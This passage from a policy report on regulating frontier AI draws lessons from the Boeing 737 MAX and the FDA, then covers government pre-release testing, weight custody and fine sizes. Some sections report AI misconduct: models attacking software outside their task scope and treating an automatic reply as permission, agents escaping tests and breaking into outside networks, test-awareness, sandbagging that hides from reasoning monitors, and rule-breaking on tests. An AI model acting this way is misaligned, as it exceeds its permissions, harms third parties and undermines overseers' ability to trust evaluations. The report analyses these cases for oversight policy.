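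The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order an unsafe plant to shut down immediately. Its maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to its *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The maximum did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the inflation data they needed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The software relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. AINonline (2020) links the use of a single sensor to Boeing's safety analysis, which did not rate the system-level risk as catastrophic.

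By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid scrutiny. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 of the aircraft, at least $1 million for each one if the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737.

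Important facts did not reach the FAA officials who needed them:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
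- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA flight-test staff did, but key certification engineers did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).
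- In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft.

Boeing submitted its formal risk assessments of MCAS more than four years into a five-year certification process. FAA managers told investigators that such late submissions were not unusual.

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that plane's previous flight, but an extra pilot in the cockpit had worked out how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving.

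After the crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

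The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff found "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39 per cent of the FAA representatives at the company who responded had perceived "undue pressure". In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), the committee's leading Republicans emphasised that the FAA had followed its process, but accepted that the FAA had to re-examine its assumptions.

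An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved, but that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. In its own report, JATR (2019), the panel asks whether poor communication helped a "relatively benign system" become a much more aggressive one without anyone considering the consequences.

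In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that Boeing's structure did not make the FAA's representatives independent enough. Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests even while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

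These findings make the approval process look worse, because they show that the FAA could approve a dangerous aircraft even when nobody skipped a required step. Congress was partly responsible, because in 2018 it had told the FAA to make full use of delegation to reduce delays. In 2020 it repealed that instruction and made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who do the FAA's checks.

Boeing's largest penalties came from prosecutors, not the FAA. In January 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine. The rest was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. In 2022 it paid $200 million to settle claims that it had misled investors. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and a judge rejected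 a proposed guilty plea. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing accepted another $243.6 million fine and promised $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance work. The judge dismissed the criminal case that November. A jury had acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged.

### How well the comparison fits frontier models

The comparison with frontier AI is strongest in the relationship between the company and the state. A bad drug, aircraft or reactor can kill many people who had no way to judge the risk, and the company knows far more about that risk than they do. The same is true of a frontier model that can help with a biological weapon. Boeing's simulator test shows why a regulator needs the right to run its own tests as well as read what a company submits. Licensed private auditors could face the same pressure as Boeing's FAA representatives,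 since developers would pay them too.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use and dose, and the FAA certifies an aircraft within limits on speed, weight and altitude. A general-purpose model has no such limits on its use. Nobody could show that it is safe for everything a user might ask. A workable approval rule would probably have to cover a short list of dangers, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a model that passed could still give harmful medical advice.

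Developers also change their models after release, often within weeks. Regulators of older products have dealt with changes for decades, but not always well. The 737 MAX was the twelfth model derived from an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and according to the inspector general, a recommendation to update the rule on such changes is still unfinished. Requiring a new approval for every update to an AI model might leave the regulator time for little else, but requiring none would let a developer get approval for a modest version and then improve it without further review.

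The comparison is weaker still because AI models can be copied. The FAA grounded the MAX in a day because airlines knew where every aircraft was. A regulator that approved a model by mistake couldn't withdraw it that way once its weights were public, and the approval would be weak evidence about copies that other people had retrained.

A regulator's hardest problem is the lack of agreed tests. Aircraft engineers can estimate rare failures from decades of data on parts, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's models with the aircraft of the 1920s and offers little prospect of certifying a model as "safe". That is fair, but the United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, when engineers knew far less than they do now. A regulator can start with crude tests and improve them,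 as long as it doesn't describe passing an early test as proof of safety.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Supporters of an approval rule can find a good example in the FDA's history. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under the law at the time, the application would take effect automatically unless the agency objected within a set period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and in the meantime doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug works and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. A frontier AI law that lets a developer release a model when officials miss a deadline would be closer to the system before 1962.

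Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, wants developers to prove to a federal regulator that their systems are safe, according to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He says that satisfying the FDA can cost around a billion dollars and regards comparable steps as the minimum for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the comparison with aircraft. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes his June essay as saying that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it does not meet high safety standards. His proposal goes further than the bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would allow suspensions only in emergencies.

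*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for licensing and independent tests before deployment. Its reason is that insurance and compensation funds assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe. This argument is persuasive for the worst risks but much weaker for ordinary errors and fraud, where courts can compensate the victims.

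*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a design for approval regulation and recommends that governments seriously consider it, but also lists preparations that should come first. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), arguing that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier models badly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the harms.

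Opponents mainly worry about delay. An analyst in the Sky News Arabia article says a drug takes ten years to reach patients, whereas a model is out of date in six months. He expects a billion-dollar approval process to destroy start-ups and leave the market to a few rich companies. He would rather make developers buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. But most of those ten years are spent on research and trials, not the FDA's review. The agency authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the company applied. A law could also exempt small developers. Insurance could add useful scrutiny, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

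Even a short review delays useful products, and regulators may underestimate the harm this does. The public can identify the victims of a dangerous drug that the FDA approved, but it rarely learns who died waiting for a good one. An official who expects blame only for approving a dangerous drug has a reason to keep asking for more data. For the same reason, an official reviewing AI models might hold back one that could have helped defenders fix their software.

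The other worry is regulatory capture, which could make an approval rule worse than none if the public trusted approvals that the industry controlled. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) uses clinical trials to argue for independent checks, but warns that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. She also objects to letting those companies help design the review. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that developers fund a standards body under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models to it voluntarily for up to 30 days, and models would later have to pass its tests before deployment in the United States. Independent experts would hold most board seats.

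The FDA's application fee is due whatever the agency decides, so industry money doesn't automatically produce regulatory capture. The MAX case suggests control over staff and information matters more. Boeing employed the people who did the FAA's checks and decided which test results the agency saw. An AI regulator could take fees from developers and still hire its own testers, choose its own tests and require developers to disclose every bad result.

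### When AI is part of a medical device

Existing regulators already control some uses of AI. The FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to an agency figure cited in *Certified Safe*. A company that sells software to find tumours in scans normally has to show the FDA that the software works for that purpose. The FAA and the NRC can likewise reject AI software in an aircraft's controls or a reactor's safety systems.

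The FDA also partly addresses the problem of updates by letting a device maker submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This works best when the company can predict what will change, which is much harder for a developer training its next general-purpose model.

Devices based on generative AI are difficult for the FDA too. In August it published a discussion paper on them, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. Users can type anything, the same question can produce different answers, and the device's maker may know little about the model it bought. The FDA suggests testing these devices in two stages, somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The first would measure knowledge, communication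 and safety on standard questions, and the second would check performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. The agency would judge the risk by how independently the device acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient.

This approach could help a frontier AI regulator because it samples a model's abilities without trying to test every possible question. But the paper does not commit the FDA to anything, and medical tests have an advantage over general ones because doctors largely agree on what a competent answer about chest pain looks like.

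The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, which the agency judges largely from what the company claims. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't market for diagnosis or treatment will usually fall outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. If a hospital product uses the same model, the FDA reviews that product for its medical purpose. The agency has no reason to ask whether the model can break into a power company's computers, and no authority over how the developer uses the model internally.

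## What government testers can learn before a release

UK AISI tests most leading models for dangers that the FDA doesn't cover, such as hacking. Its published results from 2026 are the best evidence of what testers learn from early testing.

### Three tests by UK AISI

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the model had to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

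The other was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI doesn't state how long it had access to the model.

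AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra focused more on the model's behaviour than on its skill. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that AISI tested the model in a simulation before its public release, with the filters that block hacking switched off. Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as permission.

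OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be right, because OpenAI simulated its staff's everyday work and AISI set up a hacking exercise. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra was simply safer than Sol.

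The third test, which AISI published on 1 December, used a better-defended network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no human security team, and a set-up error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start.

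CAISI has published much less. In July it and UK AISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was less skilled at hacking than the leading closed American models, according to AISI. The two bodies also published results from joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. These are still among the few American pre-release test results that are public.

### Whether a finding changed a release

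No public record shows that a government test delayed or stopped a frontier model's release. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed about as well on AISI's hardest tasks, but OpenAI did not restrict it in the same way. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos on those tasks. The companies made different decisions on similar scores because each set its own policy.

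OpenAI evidently knew about AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra when it released the model, since Socket discusses them in its analysis of the launch documents. The company added safeguards, but it attributes them to the model's hacking skill and the July break-in. OpenAI said that AISI had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version had tighter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The public learned the results two weeks after the model went on sale.

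The June directive against Anthropic is the clearest case of a finding that led to models being taken off the market. However, those models were already in use, and the letter from Senator Schiff's office does not identify who found the jailbreak.

Testing may have more effect on safeguards than on release dates. The British government says the AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers to find weaknesses and fix them before wide use. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, DSIT, the government department that runs AISI, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The department is praising its own institute, and developers might have made those improvements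 anyway.

The results also help people who have no say over the release. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences and take old systems offline. That warning would have been more useful before the model went on sale.

### What a test can miss

A model's score depends on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI limited each Mythos attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A criminal with more money or patience might get further, so the published scores are weaker evidence of what a model can't do than of what it can.

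An access law should guarantee government testers a version of the model with safeguards and one without. They need the first to see how well the safeguards work, and the second because a test with safeguards on may badly underestimate what a thief could do with the weights. CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI include versions without safeguards, according to HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts*.

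A harder problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its September results. A model that thinks it is in a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it expects to be graded, so testers can't simply correct for the effect. In April, an AI agent in a closed AISI test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of a staff member and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

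Models can also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that when told to underperform, GPT-6 Astra could do so without being detected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. This evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to hide, so it doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted. But it does mean that reading a model's reasoning is a weaker check than it used to be. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules to complete its hacking tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 12.6 per cent of cases, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

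Test questions lose their value once they spread online, because developers may train on them without meaning to. OpenAI reports a perfect score on a public hacking benchmark in *Path to Astra*, and says it built a private one because of this concern. CAISI has begun to build its own tests with the contractor Scale AI. The first contains 600 chemistry questions, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models answered about 67 per cent correctly. They also usually answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

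Even a sound result can go out of date within weeks. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the first. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and solved a second network, which the earlier version had never completed, in three of ten. New tools can matter as much as a new version. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated its safety documents to cover "always-on agents" that run on the same model. Someone who had tested only the September chatbot would have known little about how the model behaves when it works unattended all day.

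### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that rigorous audits require more than questioning a model and reading its answers.

Later experiments support them, with some reservations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. The result is striking, but the experiment was very small and the organisers had planted the flaw themselves.

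AISI used a similar game to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. Its testers could not reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose. Questioning the models failed because they convincingly imitated weaker ones. Retraining a model on a correct answer recovered its full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that the model had been underperforming deliberately.

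If legislators want this kind of evidence, the statute has to require the developer to let testers retrain a copy of the model on the developer's servers, because chat access alone is not enough.

### How many models the testing bodies can handle

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. OpenAI released major models in late June, early September and mid-November, or about one every ten weeks. If all five developers kept that pace, testers would receive around 25 major models a year, plus smaller versions and updates. AISI has come closest to that rate. It had tested more than 30 systems in the two years to December 2025, according to *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025).

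If CAISI spent its entire $10 million a year on testing those 25 models, it would have $400,000 for each. On the same basis, UK AISI's £66 million would provide about £2.6 million for each. The EU's AI Office planned for more than 140 staff, but most have other work, and the office has not published a separate budget for testing frontier models.

None of the three can match the industry's pay. Most American federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and UK AISI has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers often offer researchers more than $300,000, excluding shares. Public bodies can offer interesting work and early access to models, which probably explains how AISI has recruited from the companies.

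CAISI is also losing some of its staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own direction. Congress could help by giving the centre a legal basis and more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee approved a bill to do so.

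Readers can use these figures to judge the access periods in the Warner bills and the June order. The table assumes 25 evenly spaced releases a year.

| Access period | Models under test at once, on average | What a well-staffed body could do |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 1.4 | Run existing tests and check the surprising results |
| 30 days | 2.1 | Also correct a faulty test and run it again |
| 45 days | 3.1 | Also retest after the developer has fixed a problem |

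Running a test is quick and cheap compared with building one. Twelve attempts at Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median pace would take about 21 days one after another, but testers can run them in parallel for a total of roughly $5,000. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. No plausible access period is long enough to design a test like that from scratch, so a testing body has to keep building new ones between releases. It therefore needs a steady budget more than two extra weeks of access.

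The downside of delaying a release can be estimated, at least for hacking. The AI Security Institute found that the best models with published weights trail the frontier by four to seven months. Holding a closed model back for 45 days would use up between a fifth and more than a third of that lead, when defenders could have been using the model. Some of that time would still be useful if officials shared their findings with defenders during the wait.

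A reasonable rule would give testers 30 days, extended to 45 only if they identify a specific serious danger. Twenty-one days is probably enough for UK AISI to run the tests it already has, but it leaves little time to fix a faulty set-up like the one in AISI's December test. On its present budget, CAISI might do little more than rerun old tests, even with 45 days.

There are still no agreed tests for loss of control or, as Khan points out, for how far AI is speeding up its own development, and giving testers more time would not supply them.

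### Incidents before release

The summer's most alarming incidents happened while companies were testing their models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into another company's network. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests, after someone mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Some of the models were unreleased, and for those, even 45 days of government access before release would have come too late.

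Government testing can cause the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of its exercises targeted real people and organisations online. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real harm, partly because a volunteer rejected a malicious change to a public software project.

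AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access to see what a capable attacker could do. It admitted that it had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through its general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. It then stopped every run within an hour. It has since promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and tests that assume a model may exceed its instructions.

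AISI published its account a week later, although no current law would have required it to be so open. But a statute that greatly expands government testing should hold the testers to the same safety rules as the companies.

### Rules on internal use

Congress could impose duties on developers earlier, when their own staff begin to use a model. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws already require some reports on internal use, but those reports depend on what the developer chose to examine. A stronger rule would give officials access to the model at that stage, or forbid internal use until the developer has certain protections in place.

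OpenAI now follows a version of the second approach voluntarily. Its system card describes tests that a model must pass before internal use, an initial period when only a few staff may use it, and monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the work. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet these conditions. A statute could give officials access when a model moves from limited to wider internal use, since a company can record that date and an inspector can check it.

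Developers have serious objections to this. A company saves many versions of a model during training and tests them constantly, so a rule that covered each one would overwhelm both the company and the government testers. Unreleased models also contain the company's most valuable research secrets. A delay at this stage would slow sales and all the work that depends on the model, including safety research. A company might respond by training abroad or by keeping a model officially "in testing" for months while its engineers used it every day.

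The first objection is a good reason to limit access to one point per model. The last objection is a reason to define internal use by what people do with a model rather than by what the company calls it.

But access at the start of internal use would still have missed the July break-ins, because they happened during earlier tests. Rules on the tests themselves would have been more relevant. They could require isolated networks, live monitoring and a prompt report when an agent gets out. Inspectors would need to understand computer security, but they would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which nobody yet does reliably.

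### Whether a government can keep the weights safe

S. 2938 and Warner's July bill would let officials hold a model's weights. Supporters can point out that the developers' security record is poor. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology, though not its models. OpenAI acknowledges that the July break-in exposed weaknesses in its controls, and it strengthened the encryption and access limits on Astra's files only afterwards.

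Governments have no better claim to trust. The Energy Department, which would receive the weights under S. 2938, has suffered many intrusions. In Britain, an attack in late November took down many online services at the department that pays benefits, and they were still down on the fifth day. That department has nothing to do with AISI, but the attack shows how uneven security can be within one government.

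A government copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft even if the government is more careful than the developer, because the developer still has its own copy. Comparing their two records can therefore mislead. Suppose the chance of theft in a given year is 2 per cent for the developer's copy and 1 per cent for the government's (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one is stolen is then almost 3 per cent. A thief would gain a model several months ahead of the best published ones and could train away its safeguards.

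The extra risk is worth taking only if officials learn something they couldn't learn otherwise. AISI got this year's most important results by running agents in its own test environment with the developers' filters off, and its accounts don't mention holding any weights. The main exception is testing that uses classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, because officials may not be able to send those questions to a company's servers. Congress could allow a temporary copy of the weights in a classified facility for these tests, with a fixed deletion date.

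## Whether the fines are large enough to matter

Even good testers learn nothing from a developer that would rather pay a fine than give them access. The maximum fines in these laws range from about $20,300 in South Korea to more than $1 billion in the EU for the largest developers.

### The deterrence test

Economists usually judge a fine by a test that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A fine deters a company when

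p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch the company and make it pay, F is the size of the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of G. The company made $1 billion in operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, or about $330 million a month, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Suppose a similar developer could add 30 per cent to one month's operating profit, or roughly $100 million, by releasing a model 30 days before the law allows, and has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a fine (both percentages are invented). At $1 million a day, the fine would be $30 million and its expected cost $15 million, so the developer would expect to gain $85 million by releasing early.

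The fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter this developer. A fine of 3 per cent of a $50 billion turnover is $1.5 billion, which would deter it even if the chance of paying were only 7 per cent.

The chance of paying a fine depends heavily on which rule is broken. Everyone can see an early release, so the only doubt is whether the government will sue and win. An unreported theft of weights might never be discovered. If the chance of paying is 10 per cent, a $1 million fine for hiding an incident has an expected cost of $100,000. Fines for concealment should therefore be much higher than fines for visible violations, but California's SB 53 applies the same maximum to an unpublished safety framework and an unreported incident.

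The gain can also be much larger than a month's profit. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion before its share sale. A launch that raised this valuation by 0.1 per cent would be worth $2 billion to shareholders.

### The fines on one scale

OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so estimates of its revenue rely on press reports. In September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of almost $70 billion. Business Today later gave about $50 billion and explained that investors had reached the higher figure by applying Anthropic's accounting methods to OpenAI. The table uses $50 billion and shows how long a developer would take to bring in revenue equal to each fine.

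| Law or bill | Fine | At $50 billion a year | At just over $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | 10.5 minutes, for each day | 17.5 hours, for each day |
| Warner's July bill | At least $100,000 a day | 1 minute, for each day | 1 hour 45 minutes, for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, reports and audits | Up to $1 million a day | 10.5 minutes, for each day | 17.5 hours, for each day |
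| FRONTIER Act, defying a suspension | Up to $10 million a day | 1 hour 45 minutes, for each day | 7.3 days, for each day |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | About 13 days |
| California | Up to $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | Up to $3 million per violation | 32 minutes | 2.2 days |
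| South Korea | Up to about $20,300 | 13 seconds | 21 minutes |

For the larger developer, a fine of $1 million a day is about 0.7 per cent of revenue, and $100,000 a day is about 0.07 per cent. If the $70 billion revenue estimate were right, those shares would be about 0.5 and 0.05 per cent, and a single $1 million fine would equal seven and a half minutes of revenue. The maximum EU fine would then rise from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

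The minimum fine in S. 2938, $1 million a day, is 73 per cent of the smaller developer's revenue. It could therefore bankrupt a start-up within months, while OpenAI could treat it as a business expense. The FRONTIER Act adjusts its duties, but not its fines, to a company's size, so the smaller developer faces the same maximum per violation as OpenAI.

Comparing fines with revenue slightly understates their effect, because companies pay them out of what remains after costs. Anthropic's operating income in the second quarter was about $11 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would have taken 9 per cent of it. But the company also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That would cover the fine for 360 years.

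The EU calculates its percentage cap from the previous financial year's turnover, so the maximum fine lags behind the revenue of a company growing this quickly. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the highest fine it could have received in 2026, at 3 per cent, was about $138 million. The same percentage of its annualised revenue in July would have been almost $2 billion.

### How wording changes the amount

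S. 2938 sets a minimum fine ("not less than"), while the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum ("up to"). The minimum makes the penalty for refusal more predictable, but a judge must apply it to a small company's honest mistake as well as a large company's defiance.

The number of violations can matter more than the fine for each. If a California court counted each day of a year-long refusal as a separate violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would rise from $1 million to $365 million. Regulators can also issue separate fines for different issues in the same case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission made eight findings against Google over its use of location data and imposed eight fines totalling €403 million, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

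Daily fines work best against a refusal that the company can end, so they are poorly suited to irreversible acts such as publishing a model's weights. Under S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, a developer could publish weights without joining the testing programme, join a week later and apparently owe as little as $7 million. The fine would stop when the developer joined, even though the published files could not be recalled. A large lump sum would be a better penalty for publishing weights unlawfully.

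A right to cure, like the one in Warner's July bill, can reduce the fine to zero, so even certain detection wouldn't deter an early release. Congress could keep this protection for honest mistakes by limiting it to first violations and making the developer give up what it earned before fixing the violation.

### What research on companies has found

Companies don't always behave as the formula predicts. Wayne Gray and John Scholz studied 6,842 American factories in *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (1993). Injuries fell by 22 per cent over the next few years at plants that safety inspectors had fined, although the fines were usually small. The fines probably made managers pay attention to hazards they had neglected.

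Fines can also influence companies that don't receive them. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward examined water pollution from American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). One additional fine cut statewide violations by about two-thirds the following year, largely because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

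*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of many studies and found little consistent evidence that punishment alone deters corporate crime. It found a clearer effect when regulators used several measures together, such as inspections and penalties.

Small fines can even increase the behaviour they penalise. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a developer's managers might similarly treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping a report.

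Frontier developers are so few that all of them would study the first penalty closely, which could make fines a stronger deterrent than in these cases. But a developer could earn far more by launching before its rivals than a factory saves by skimping on safety, so fines may deter it less.

### The record of data protection fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best available test of turnover-based fines on technology companies. It allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts €7.1 billion in fines between May 2018 and January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. Nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies. The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1 per cent of the company's revenue the year before,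 far below the legal maximum.

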